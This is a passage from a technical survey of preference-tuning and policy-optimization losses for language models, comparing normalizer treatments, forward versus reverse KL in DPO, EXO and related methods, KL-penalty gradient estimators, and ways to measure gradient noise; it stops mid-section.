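The experiments used 16 responses per prompt on competition mathematics. Training with the estimated normalizer was highly unstable and could collapse even at a much larger $\beta$, while the mean-reward version remained stable. On two years of AIME problems, the mean-reward version averaged 19.6% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 13.8% for GRPO, and 44.0% with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 32.2% for GRPO. Its advantage over GSPO, a stronger variant of GRPO, disappeared on the larger model, where GSPO scored 43.96%.

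These runs used rewards of −1 and 1 and values of $\beta$ between 0.005 and 0.1, so the reward range was 20 to 400 times $\beta$, which makes the exponentials in $\hat Z$ extreme. An estimated normalizer can work when $\beta$ is large enough or the prompts are easy enough, so CBPO's stable training with 24 responses does not contradict the result.

### Comparing the remedies

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, compare three ways of handling the normalizer. For a single prompt, they split the mean-reward loss into two parts:

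$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big[\big(\tilde R(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[R]\big)^2\Big] = \mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[\tilde R(y)\big] + \beta^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi)^2.$$

The variance is zero at the current round's target policy. The second part is smallest when the policy does not change, and it accounts for all of the bias of the mean-reward baseline. Subtracting the mean regularized reward, as AGRO does, would remove this part.

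The table gives their upper bounds on the amount of training needed to bring the final policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable reward, leaving out other factors. All three methods reset the reference to the latest policy in each round.

| Treatment of the normalizer | Gradient steps | Responses in total | What controls the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ | a stronger KL penalty in each round |
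| Estimated normalizer | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | about $1/\varepsilon$ responses per prompt |
| Pairing two responses | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | nothing, the loss is unbiased |

Pairing is best on both measures. To reach an error of 0.01, the estimated normalizer would need about 100 responses per prompt, while pairing would need two. The rates are upper bounds for policies that are linear in fixed features, so they do not prove that the other methods must be slower on a real network. The mean-reward and paired losses have the further advantage of being convex everywhere in this linear setting, while the loss with an estimated normalizer is convex only near the current policy.

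AGRO extends pairing to larger groups by subtracting the group's mean from each regularized reward. Extra responses then reduce noise in the gradient estimate without changing the solution.

The regression loss in *DeepVideo-R1* subtracts the group mean from both the rewards and the policy's log-ratios, which cancels $Z$, and then divides each by its standard deviation, which also removes the scale. A policy proportional to $\pi_t(y)\,e^{cR(y)}$ therefore fits perfectly for any positive $c$, so the regression determines the direction of the update but not its size. A separate KL penalty and the number of steps have to set how far the policy moves.

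Another remedy is to learn the normalizer. Pairing cannot cancel it in token-level losses, because two responses soon have different prefixes and each prefix has its own partition function. *TokenRatio* (2026) describes a small network that sits on top of the language model and predicts $\log Z$ for each prefix. The network's gradients do not flow into the language model. A learned normalizer pools information across prompts, so it needs fewer responses per prompt, but errors in its predictions become errors in the baseline.

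One can also estimate the normalizer at a larger $\beta$ than the one used for training. According to Cheng and colleagues, A\*-PO uses 0.5 for the estimate and 0.001 for the policy. The larger value makes the exponentials less extreme and the estimate less noisy. However, it gives the soft value of a different objective, and this soft value is lower than the one required for the smaller $\beta$.

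### Two warnings from variational inference

Researchers in variational inference, who also approximate distributions with unknown normalizers, had already warned that the number of samples must grow roughly as the exponential of a KL divergence. The same limit applies here because a response can enter the group only if the reference policy produces it. This means $p_n(y)$ is at most $n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so the KL divergence of $p_n$ from the reference is at most $\log n$. Reproducing a target whose divergence from the reference is 10 therefore takes at least about 22,000 samples per prompt.

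This warning also applies to methods that rebuild the target policy from one batch of reference responses, including weighted maximum likelihood and NCA. It also matches the threshold for the estimated normalizer. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a very small $\beta$, the target policy is the reference restricted to correct responses. Its divergence from the reference is $\log(1/p)$, whose exponential is $1/p$.

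Paired and self-normalized losses have the same solution with two responses per prompt as with 2,000. Training can still require many responses, because a response that never occurs in any group never receives a direct update. Refreshing the sampler reduces the number needed. If training approaches a distant target in ten stages by gradually increasing the weight on the reward, the divergences between successive stages add up to no more than the total divergence of 10. A typical stage then needs only a few responses per prompt.

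Phan and colleagues give a way to check whether a group is large enough. The quantity $\log n+\sum_i u_i\log u_i$ estimates the target's divergence from the reference using only the normalized weights. On average it exceeds the true value by less than $\log 2\approx 0.69$, and it never exceeds $\log n$. A value close to $\log n$ means one response has nearly all the weight and the group is probably too small.

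A more accurate objective can also have a less useful gradient. The importance-weighted autoencoder trains a sampling distribution by maximizing the average of $\log\hat Z$ over groups of $K$ samples. In the notation used here, samples come from the policy, and each term of $\hat Z$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}/\pi(y)$. With $K=1$, this objective equals $J/\beta$. As $K$ grows, it approaches $\log Z$ for any policy with full support, so improving the policy raises it less and less. Finke and Thiéry (2019), in *On importance-weighted autoencoders*, explain that the ratio of the gradient's mean to its standard deviation falls as $1/\sqrt K$, a result they credit to Rainforth and colleagues.

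BRAIn does not have this problem, because its average step approaches the gradient of the forward KL, which is not zero away from the target. In the running example, the length of the average first step grows from 0.24 with two responses to 0.38 with four and 0.48 in the limit, while the noise falls. Finke and Thiéry recommend self-normalized estimators like this one for the same reason. The warning applies to a policy trained to maximize the multi-sample bound itself. Such training would be harder for text, because the usual way to reduce its variance requires samples that vary smoothly with the parameters, and tokens do not.

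Finke and Thiéry also suggest that a small sample can help because its bias may favor the reverse KL, whose gradient sometimes leads to faster convergence. They can show this only for smoothly varying samples, but BRAIn behaves the same way in the example. Its average first step is about 1 degree from the policy gradient with two responses, 11 degrees with four and 22 degrees with an unlimited number. The number of responses per prompt therefore partly determines which divergence training follows, and this can change the final policy when the network cannot represent the target exactly.

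## Choosing which divergence the loss minimizes

A loss without target bias leads to the target policy if the network can represent it and training runs long enough. Real runs rarely meet both conditions, and the divergence the loss minimizes then determines which errors remain. For example, the trained policy may miss some good responses or produce bad ones along with the good.

### The squared loss is a variance

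Let $h(y) = \log \pi(y)/\pi^*(y)$ be the log-ratio of the policy to the target. The regularized reward is then $\tilde R(y) = \beta\log Z - \beta h(y)$. The squared loss on pairs, like AGRO's loss, measures the variance of this reward, so for independent responses from the same source $\mu$

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\big[(D-\Delta)^2\big] = 2\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\mu}[h(y)].$$

The squared loss on reward differences is therefore a multiple of the log-variance loss, $\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_\mu[h]$, which Richter, Boustati and colleagues studied in *VarGrad* (2020) for variational inference. They wanted to approximate Bayesian posteriors, whose normalizing constants are as hard to compute as $Z$. The log of the normalizing constant only adds a constant to $h$, which doesn't change the variance, so the loss can be computed without it.

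Their central result is that the on-policy gradient of this loss equals the gradient of the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. To prove it, hold $\mu$ fixed and differentiate. The target does not depend on the parameters, so $\nabla h = \nabla\log\pi$ and

$$\nabla\,\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_\mu[h] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[h\,\nabla\log\pi] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[h]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[\nabla\log\pi].$$

Now set $\mu=\pi$. The average score is zero, which removes the last term. The gradient of the reverse KL reduces to the same expression:

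$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y)\,h(y) + \sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[h\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

Since $J = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, a descent step on the log-variance loss is $\nabla J/\beta$.

The substitution $\mu=\pi$ must come after differentiation. If the sampling distribution also varies with the parameters, the gradient gains an extra term, $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_\pi[(h-\mathbb{E}_\pi[h])^2\,\nabla\log\pi]$. To avoid this term, the code draws the responses, treats them as fixed data, and differentiates the sample variance of their log-ratios. The result is the RLOO estimator, up to the factor $\beta$.

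Training on other data with full support leaves the minimum unchanged, as with AGRO, but changes the optimization path. If the policy cannot reach the target, the minimum can change too.

### When the target is out of reach

Suppose a response has two halves, each in French or English. The target policy writes 54% of its responses entirely in French, 44% entirely in English and 1% in each of the two mixtures. A weak model chooses the language of each half independently, so it cannot match the target. The table shows the weak model's best fit under each direction of KL.

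| Policy | All French | Mixed | All English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 54% | 2% | 44% |
| Best fit under forward KL | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Best fit under reverse KL | 96% | 4% | 0% |

Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the target's responses, so it heavily penalizes the policy for making any of them rare. Its best fit matches the overall share of French, 55%, in each half of the response, and half of the policy's responses mix French and English. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses, so it penalizes the policy for producing responses that are rare under the target. Its best fit produces almost no English.

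A real language model conditions each word on the text before it, so it would learn this pattern. But *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu et al., 2024) cites a proof that models that generate text token by token cannot represent every distribution of the target's form. Judging a finished text can be easier than generating texts in the right proportions.

### What variational inference measured

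The policy's own samples give an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL gradient, but reverse KL is generally not convex. In the bilingual example, it has a second local minimum, where the policy writes 95% of its responses in English. *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (McNamara, Loper and Regier, 2025) proves that forward KL is strictly convex in the natural parameters of an exponential family, a class that includes Gaussians and softmax distributions with one logit per outcome. In the paper's experiments, training on forward KL gave better posteriors than training on reverse KL, which often stopped at poor local optima.

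Their method relies on exact samples from the target. A Bayesian model can provide these by simulating a parameter and then a dataset, because the parameter is an exact posterior sample for that dataset. This does not work for a single fixed dataset, where self-normalized importance sampling gives biased gradients.

Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and Variational Inference*, measured what happens when training uses responses from elsewhere. GFlowNets are models that build an object such as a molecule step by step and aim to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. A common loss for them is trajectory balance. For text, where each response can be built in only one order, it takes the form

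$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{R(y)}{\beta} + c\Big)^2,$$

where $c$ is a learned estimate of $\log Z$. On-policy, its gradient with respect to the policy is twice that of reverse KL, and $c$ acts as a baseline. Replacing $c$ with the best constant for each batch gives the log-variance loss.

In one test, Whitammer and colleagues trained models to learn a distribution over causal graphs with four nodes, few enough to enumerate every graph and compute the exact error. They measured error by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect fit. Reverse KL had an error of 0.125 on-policy and 0.605 on exploratory data with importance weights. Trajectory balance had an error of 0.123 on-policy and about 0.00001 on exploratory data without importance weights. Reverse KL has the same average gradient on-policy as it does on exploratory data with importance weights,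 so the researchers attribute its higher error on exploratory data to the variance of the weights.

Forward KL performed worse in these experiments. On a grid with four separate high-reward regions, it found all four quickly but fitted their shape imprecisely. In the molecule experiments, where it needed importance weights, the correlation between log-probability and log-reward did not exceed 0.1 in any setting.

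Language models share some of these conditions. They can sample from the policy and compute exact probabilities, so the on-policy gradient of reverse KL can be estimated without bias. They also produce long sequences, so importance weights on whole responses have very high variance. But the unbiased form of forward KL that McNamara and colleagues use requires exact samples from the target policy, which are available only in supervised fine-tuning on text from the source the model should imitate. Language models have an advantage because training starts from a reference policy that already covers many good responses, whereas the GFlowNets had to discover them.

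### DPO and EXO on a pair

Direct losses avoid importance weights by comparing the target with the policy only on the responses at hand. For two responses, normalize $e^{R}$ and $e^{\hat r}$ so that each sums to one over the pair. The target's share for $y$ is then $\sigma(D)$ and the policy's share is $\sigma(\Delta)$. DPO minimizes the forward KL between these shares, with the label in place of $\sigma(D)$. The method of Ji and colleagues, efficient exact optimization (EXO), minimizes the reverse KL. Differentiating gives the weight on the score difference $g$ in each case:

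$$\text{forward: }\ \beta\,[\sigma(D)-\sigma(\Delta)], \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: }\ \beta\,\sigma'(\Delta)\,(D-\Delta).$$

Like DPO's weight, EXO's weight is RLOO's residual times a positive factor. EXO's factor uses the sigmoid's slope at the policy's current gap, while DPO's uses the slope at a point between that gap and the true gap.

DPO can use a hard label, but reverse KL becomes infinite with one because it divides by the loser's share, which is zero. EXO therefore sets the shares to $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, which gives each pair a finite target gap of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. The table shows the weights, without the factor $\beta$, for $\varepsilon=0.01$, which gives a gap of 4.6.

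| Loss | Δ = −4 | Δ = −2 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard label | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| DPO, smoothed label | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.11 | −0.008 |
| EXO, smoothed label | 0.15 | 0.69 | 1.15 | 0.27 | −0.003 |

DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly. EXO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy scores about equally, and little to those it ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin. This makes EXO less sensitive to mislabeled pairs, but it also corrects real mistakes more slowly.

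Smoothing is a separate change from reversing the KL, and a smoothed DPO loss also has a finite target gap. EXO combines smoothing with the reverse KL, so comparing it with ordinary DPO does not isolate the effect of either change.

### A KL over a few responses is not a KL over all of them

Ji and colleagues prove that EXO's gradient approaches that of the true reverse KL as the number of responses per prompt, $K$, goes to infinity. With soft labels, the DPO loss for groups approaches the true forward KL in the same way. They conclude that DPO spreads probability over the gaps between good responses, while EXO concentrates it on the best ones.

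We can infer little about training on pairs from these limits. In the bilingual example with exact soft labels, $\beta=1$ and a dataset in which all four kinds of response appear equally often, the weak model mixes languages in 50.0% of its responses when trained on pairs with DPO and in 49.9% with EXO. Minimizing the reverse KL over all responses would have given 4%. Each pair counts equally no matter how often the policy would write its two responses, so the loss puts no extra weight on the mixtures, even though the policy now writes them half the time.

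The squared loss on the same pairs has the same solution as EXO. But when the pairs are sampled from the current policy, its gradient is that of the true reverse KL, so training converges to a policy that writes almost every response in French. In this example, sampling from the current policy matters much more than the direction of the KL on each pair.

### Does the direction of KL explain DPO's results?

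Ji and colleagues used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to compare the methods on Reddit summarization. They used GPT-4 to judge the summaries against those the model produced before preference training.

| Training signal | DPO | EXO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded preferences | 57% | 83% | – |
| Reward model | 70% | 88.5% | 77% |

In the second row, DPO and EXO used responses sampled from the starting model and soft labels from the reward model's scores. This change alone raised DPO by 13 points, so the labels and responses explain part of its shortfall. EXO still led by 18.5 points, but both methods used the same hyperparameters, which may suit one loss better than the other.

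Ji and colleagues tested the effect of direction more closely in a smaller experiment, where they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews using a known reward. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from four to eight made DPO's trade-off between reward and KL divergence worse, while EXO's began to stabilize. This fits their explanation, because a larger group brings each loss closer to its KL divergence over all responses.

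Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, extended the comparison to the whole family of f-divergences, which average a convex function of the ratio between two distributions. They apply the divergence to the two normalized shares and use smoothed labels throughout. They also swap the names of the two KL divergences, calling DPO's reverse KL. On the Anthropic dialogue data, the win rate changed smoothly as they moved from EXO's divergence to DPO's and peaked one tenth of the way from EXO. Their sweep separates the effect of the divergence from that of the smoothing better than the EXO comparison does. However, the DPO and EXO figures in their main comparison come from Ji and colleagues, so those figures do not independently replicate the gap between the two methods.

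The advantage was much smaller on general chat with newer models. There, Han and colleagues combined their loss with SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over tokens. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that corrects for length, the combination beat SimPO by 0.6 to 2.2 points across four models. They reported the best result over a range of divergences, and picking the best would by itself produce some gain.

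*Beyond RLHF* (2025) provides evidence that the direction of the KL divergence is not important. One of its methods, preference distillation, minimizes forward KL on pairs with soft labels from a reward model. Another minimizes reverse KL with reinforcement learning. The study used the same summarization task and measured GPT-4 win rates against human references.

| Method | Direction | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
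|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | forward, hard labels | 47.3% | 55.6% |
| Preference maximum likelihood | forward, hard labels | 49.1% | 59.0% |
| Preference distillation | forward, soft labels | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | reverse | 73.0% | 84.0% |

Preference maximum likelihood is DPO with the reference policy moved from the pairwise term to an explicit KL penalty, and preference distillation uses the same penalty. Compared with DPO, the penalty roughly halved the divergence from the reference but added only 2 to 3 points. The large gain came with the reward model's graded labels, and once those were in use, reversing the KL made almost no difference.

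The two sets of results are consistent if DPO's main problem on this task was its hard labels on old responses. EXO's finite gaps and smaller weights on badly misranked pairs would then also help, without making the policy concentrate on the best responses. No experiment here tests this directly. A direct test would compare smoothed DPO with EXO on identical fresh pairs, with $\beta$ tuned separately for each.

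### Forward KL as weighted fine-tuning

Forward KL can also lead to a loss without rejected responses. Du, Li and colleagues propose this in *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025). Their method, Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), rewrites the average under the target as an average under the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log\pi(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}\,\log\pi(y)\right].$$

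Training is then ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a positive weight on each response, so the loss cannot fall without limit as a response becomes less and less likely.

The identity holds only if the responses are sampled from the reference policy. If they come from another source $\mu$ and the weights stay the same, the policy converges to a distribution proportional to $\mu(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. In the three-response example with data frequencies (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), that distribution is (0.480, 0.353, 0.167) instead of the target (0.705, 0.260, 0.035). Du and colleagues train on existing preference datasets, so this bias applies to their experiments.

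The normalizer adds another problem. An error in $Z$ shared by all responses to a prompt would only change how much that prompt counts. But VAR estimates $Z$ for a prompt $x_i$ from the $B$ responses in the batch, most of which answer other prompts:

$$\hat Z(x_i) = \frac1B\sum_{j=1}^B \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x_i)\,e^{R(x_i,y_j)/\beta}.$$

Du and colleagues justify this by assuming that the batch is spread uniformly over all possible responses. But a response to a different prompt has almost no probability given $x_i$, so if the formula uses whole-response probabilities, the term for $y_i$ dominates the sum. The weight becomes roughly $B/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)$, and the reward cancels.

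VAR nevertheless performed well. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, its average reward on dialogue was 67.3, compared with 68.2 for GRPO, and an epoch took 42 minutes, compared with almost three hours for GRPO. It also beat DPO on most models. On a set of four benchmarks, increasing the batch size from 2 to 8 raised the average score only from 67.5 to 68.4, and estimating $Z$ from dedicated reference samples gave 68.3. In those runs, VAR trained on the best-scoring response to each prompt, so imitating good responses may explain much of the gain. Comparing VAR with plain fine-tuning on the same responses would have tested this, but the main comparisons do not include it.

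### Changing the divergence without changing the solution

Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, show that the squared log-ratio is one member of a large family. Any f-divergence $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[f(\pi(y)/\pi^*(y))]$ has a matching loss

$$\mathcal{L}_f(h) = \int_0^h \big[f'(e^t)-f'(1)\big]\,dt.$$

The on-policy gradient of $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the gradient of the divergence. On any data with full support, the loss's minimizer is the target policy, because $\mathcal{L}_f$ is smallest at $h=0$.

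For reverse KL, $f(u)=u\log u$ and the loss is $\tfrac12h^2$. For forward KL, $f(u)=-\log u$ and the loss is $h+e^{-h}-1$. Their derivatives, $h$ and $1-e^{-h}$, multiply the score in the gradient. If the policy gives a response $e^2\approx7.4$ times the target's probability, the multipliers are 2 and 0.86. If it gives the response $1/7.4$ of the target's probability, they are −2 and −6.4. Forward KL corrects probabilities that are too low much more strongly than ones that are too high. The exponential also makes its gradient noisy, because a few responses whose probability is far too low can dominate a batch.

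These formulas need $\log Z$, which Fawkes and Hartford replace with the constant that minimizes the loss over the batch. This recovers the log-variance loss for the squared loss, and gives the same step as BRAIn for forward KL with on-policy samples.

In their grid experiment, forward KL found all four high-reward regions sooner than the squared loss did. The Pearson divergence, which concentrates more than reverse KL, stayed at the first region it found. They also trained language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, using responses that were 50 updates old. The losses that favored coverage produced higher-entropy policies, and training needed neither clipping nor importance weights.

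The language-model experiments replaced $h$ with $\beta h$ because the original exponentials overflow when $\beta$ is small, and this changes the divergence. Fawkes and Hartford index a family of divergences by $\alpha$, with forward KL at 0 and reverse KL at 1. Substituting $\beta h$ into the forward-KL loss gives the member with $\alpha=1-\beta$, up to a constant factor. At $\beta=0.005$, $\alpha$ is 0.995, which is formally almost reverse KL. This loss still differs from the reverse-KL loss for responses whose regularized reward is far from the soft value, so the experiments do test a change of divergence, but a milder one than a switch to forward KL.

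### The reference penalty is an estimator too

The KL penalty toward the reference is separate from the divergence between the policy and the target, but training must estimate its gradient from samples too. A common shortcut is to write an estimate of the KL into the loss and apply automatic differentiation. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) show that this usually gives the wrong gradient. The KL is an average over the policy's own samples, so changing the policy also changes which samples appear, and differentiating the estimate misses that effect.

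Let $\rho(y)=\log\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The table shows what three popular estimates produce on fresh samples.

| Estimate in the loss | Unbiased for the KL? | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | yes | zero |
| $\rho+e^{-\rho}-1$ | yes | that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ |
| $\tfrac12\rho^2$ | no | that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as intended |

The gradient of $\rho$ is the score, which averages to zero, so this penalty adds noise and no regularization. The gradient of $\tfrac12\rho^2$ is $\rho\,\nabla\log\pi$, which averages to the correct KL gradient by the same calculation as in the VarGrad proof. So $\tfrac12\rho^2$ is the only estimate with the correct gradient, although it is also the only one that is biased as an estimate of the KL's value.

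Practitioners often choose $\rho+e^{-\rho}-1$ because it estimates the value with less variance than $\rho$. This is Fawkes and Hartford's forward-KL loss, with the reference in place of the target. As a penalty it pulls the policy toward the reference, but in combination with a reward it changes the solution to

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-R(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the three-response example, this gives (0.681, 0.224, 0.096), so the worst response is almost three times as likely as under the target policy. Tang and Munos found such penalties in widely used open-source libraries and in the pseudocode for GRPO.

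The error has little effect while the policy stays near the reference, where the two directions of KL are almost equal. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics, this penalty and the correct one gave similar rewards at the same KL divergence. The plain log-ratio was the least efficient, as expected, because it has no effect as a penalty. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, with the smaller model's policy starting far from the larger one's. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while the penalty with the reversed direction made little progress.

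Applying the penalty separately to each token causes another error. An early token affects which tokens follow and therefore their penalties. The correct gradient multiplies each token's score by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response, but token-level losses use only the token's own log-ratio. In the imitation experiment, the full-sequence gradient reduced the KL faster than the best token-level version.

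On a fixed dataset, none of these estimates gives the KL gradient. Minimizing the average of $\rho$ would now push the policy away from the data, because the average score no longer vanishes. The square still has a useful role. Expanding the pairwise loss gives

$$(D-\Delta)^2 = D^2 - 2D\Delta + \Delta^2,$$

in which $\Delta^2$ is the penalty for moving away from the reference. For two independent responses from $\mu$, its average is $2\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu[\rho]$. According to Tang and Munos, the squared log-ratio is the only penalty that preserves the optimal policy on off-policy data.

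This variance measures movement only on responses in the dataset. If the data contain only A and B, C is again unconstrained. The penalty is then zero for a policy that gives C 98% and A and B 1% each, although its KL divergence from the uniform reference is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.10.

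## Measuring and reducing gradient variance

Bias determines where the average step leads, and variance determines how closely any single step follows that average. To compare losses whose pair weights have different scales, divide the variance of a step $G$ by the squared length of its mean:

$$\text{relative noise} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\|\mathbb{E}[G]\|^2}.$$

At a relative noise of 1, the typical error in the gradient estimate is as large as the mean gradient. Averaging the gradients from $n$ independent steps divides the relative noise by $n$, so a loss with a relative noise of 12 requires six times as many pairs per batch as one with a relative noise of 2 to reach the same relative noise.

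### Splitting the variance by source

A DPO step depends on a random prompt, two random responses and a random label. The law of total variance assigns a part of the variance to each:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid x]\big)}_{V_{\text{prompt}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid x,y,y']\,\big|\,x\big)\big]}_{V_{\text{responses}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G\mid x,y,y')\big]}_{V_{\text{label}}}.$$

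The split shows what a larger budget would buy. With $B$ prompts per batch, $n$ independent pairs per prompt and $l$ labels per pair, the variance of the batch average is

$$\frac1B\left[V_{\text{prompt}} + \frac1n\left(V_{\text{responses}} + \frac{V_{\text{label}}}{l}\right)\right].$$

More prompts reduce every part, while more labels reduce only the last.

The label part has a simple formula. For a given pair, the step is $w(\Delta)\,g$ with probability $p$ and $-w(-\Delta)\,g$ otherwise, where $w$ is the pair weight and $g$ the difference of the two scores. The two weights add up to $\beta$ for DPO and to $2/\beta$ for IPO, whatever the value of $\Delta$. The label part is therefore

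$$\text{DPO:}\quad \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\,\|g\|^2\big] \qquad\qquad \text{IPO:}\quad \tfrac{4}{\beta^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\,\|g\|^2\big].$$

This noise remains even when the policy reaches its target. In the three-response example, DPO on pairs sampled from the policy has a variance of 0.077 at the uniform starting policy and 0.049 at the target policy, where its mean step is zero. RLOO has zero variance at the target because all regularized rewards are equal there.

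### A protocol for a training run

The three parts can be estimated from inner products of steps. If two steps have independent errors, the errors cancel on average in their inner product, leaving the squared length of their shared mean. Squaring an averaged gradient gives an estimate that is too large on average, because it includes the noise that averaging didn't remove.

1. Freeze a checkpoint and draw a few hundred prompts.
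2. Sample four responses to each prompt and form two pairs with no response in common.
3. Obtain two independent labels for each pair, and compute the training step for each labelled pair separately.
4. Average the four quantities in the table.

| Symbol | Quantity to average |
|---|---|
| $S$ | Squared length of a step |
| $L$ | Inner product of two steps on the same pair, with independent labels |
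| $P$ | Inner product of two steps on the same prompt, with different pairs |
| $M$ | Inner product of two steps on different prompts |

The label part is then $S-L$, the response part is $L-P$, and the prompt part is $P-M$. The relative noise of a single labelled pair is $(S-M)/M$.

Hundreds of full language model gradients are too large to store, but a fixed random projection to a few thousand dimensions preserves their inner products on average. A preference model that outputs $p$ can replace the second label, since $L$ is also the average squared length of the label-averaged step. Repeating the measurement on separate sets of prompts is a useful check. If the estimates of $M$ scatter around zero, the sample is too small to determine the relative noise.

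A stored dataset with one labelled pair per prompt gives only $S$ and $M$, so it shows the total noise but not its sources. When a model's log-probabilities can't be computed exactly, estimating them adds another source of noise.

### Noise in the three-response example

With only one prompt, prompt sampling adds no variance. Two responses drawn from the uniform policy form one of nine equally likely ordered pairs. Six of these pairs contain two different responses, and each gives a DPO step of $\pm0.25\,g$ with squared length 0.125. The other three give a zero step, so the average squared length is 0.0833. The mean step has squared length 0.00625, so the relative noise is $(0.0833-0.00625)/0.00625 \approx 12.3$.

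The table gives the same calculation for other estimators, and for rewards ten times smaller and four times larger. Every estimator uses two responses per step.

| Estimator | Rewards 0.25, 0.2, 0.1 | Rewards 2.5, 2, 1 | Rewards 10, 8, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| REINFORCE, exact mean reward as baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RLOO | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| DPO, one random label | 1,030 | 12.3 | 2.9 |
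| DPO, averaged over the label | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| DPO, higher reward always wins | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

RLOO is four times as noisy as REINFORCE with the exact mean because its baseline is a single random reward. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give exact variances for both estimators. In the example, their formulas put the relative noise of RLOO with $n$ responses at

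$$\frac1n + \frac{3}{n(n-1)}.$$

The second term is the noise added by estimating the baseline. It accounts for 1.5 of the 2.0 with two responses, but only 0.25 of the 0.5 with four. Any fixed baseline within 0.76 of the true mean of 1.83 gives less noise than two-response RLOO, so a rough estimate stored from earlier training may be good enough.

Most of the noise in DPO's gradient comes from the randomness of the preference label. Averaging over the two possible labels would reduce the noise from 12.3 to 2.0. A label shows which response won but not by how much, so DPO needs many labels to capture the size of the reward gap, while RLOO gets it from a single pair. Always labeling the higher-reward response as the winner also removes the randomness, but it biases DPO.

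This ranking can change in other settings. The figure for REINFORCE without a baseline depends on the arbitrary zero point of the reward, and subtracting 1.83 from every reward would reduce it to 0.5. DPO becomes less noisy than REINFORCE without a baseline when reward gaps are large, because the better response then wins almost every time. The comparison also assumes that RLOO has exact rewards, but in preference tuning the rewards come from a model fitted to labels, so label noise causes errors in the rewards. DPO can reuse stored pairs without generating new responses, and using six pairs per step would reduce its noise to about 2. Relative noise measures scatter around each estimator's own mean, so an estimator can have low relative noise even when its mean points in the wrong direction.

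### More prompts or more responses per prompt

A fixed budget of $N$ responses can be divided among many prompts or concentrated on a few. With $m$ responses per prompt and a fixed baseline for each prompt, the variance of the gradient estimate is $(m\,V_{\text{prompt}} + V_1)/N$, where $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance of the expected gradient across prompts and $V_1$ is the variance of a single-response estimate within a prompt. The variance is therefore lowest with one response per prompt.

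*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports a measurement that agrees with this. At the same total number of responses, using eight per prompt gave a noisier policy gradient than spreading them over more prompts, and the gap was larger when the prompts came from several domains. The test used baselines computed from eight separate responses generated beforehand, so the result leaves out the main benefit of a group, a better baseline.

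The group size in RLOO trades off the two effects. If every prompt had the same within-prompt noise as the running example, the best group size would be $1+\sqrt{3V_1/V_{\text{prompt}}}$. That is four responses when $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is a third of $V_1$, and two when it is three times $V_1$.

### Updating both responses or only one

An estimator can use a second response as a baseline without changing that response's probability. Write $s(y)$ for the score and $f(y,y')$ for the residual, which changes sign when the responses swap places. For independent samples from the policy, these two steps have the same mean:

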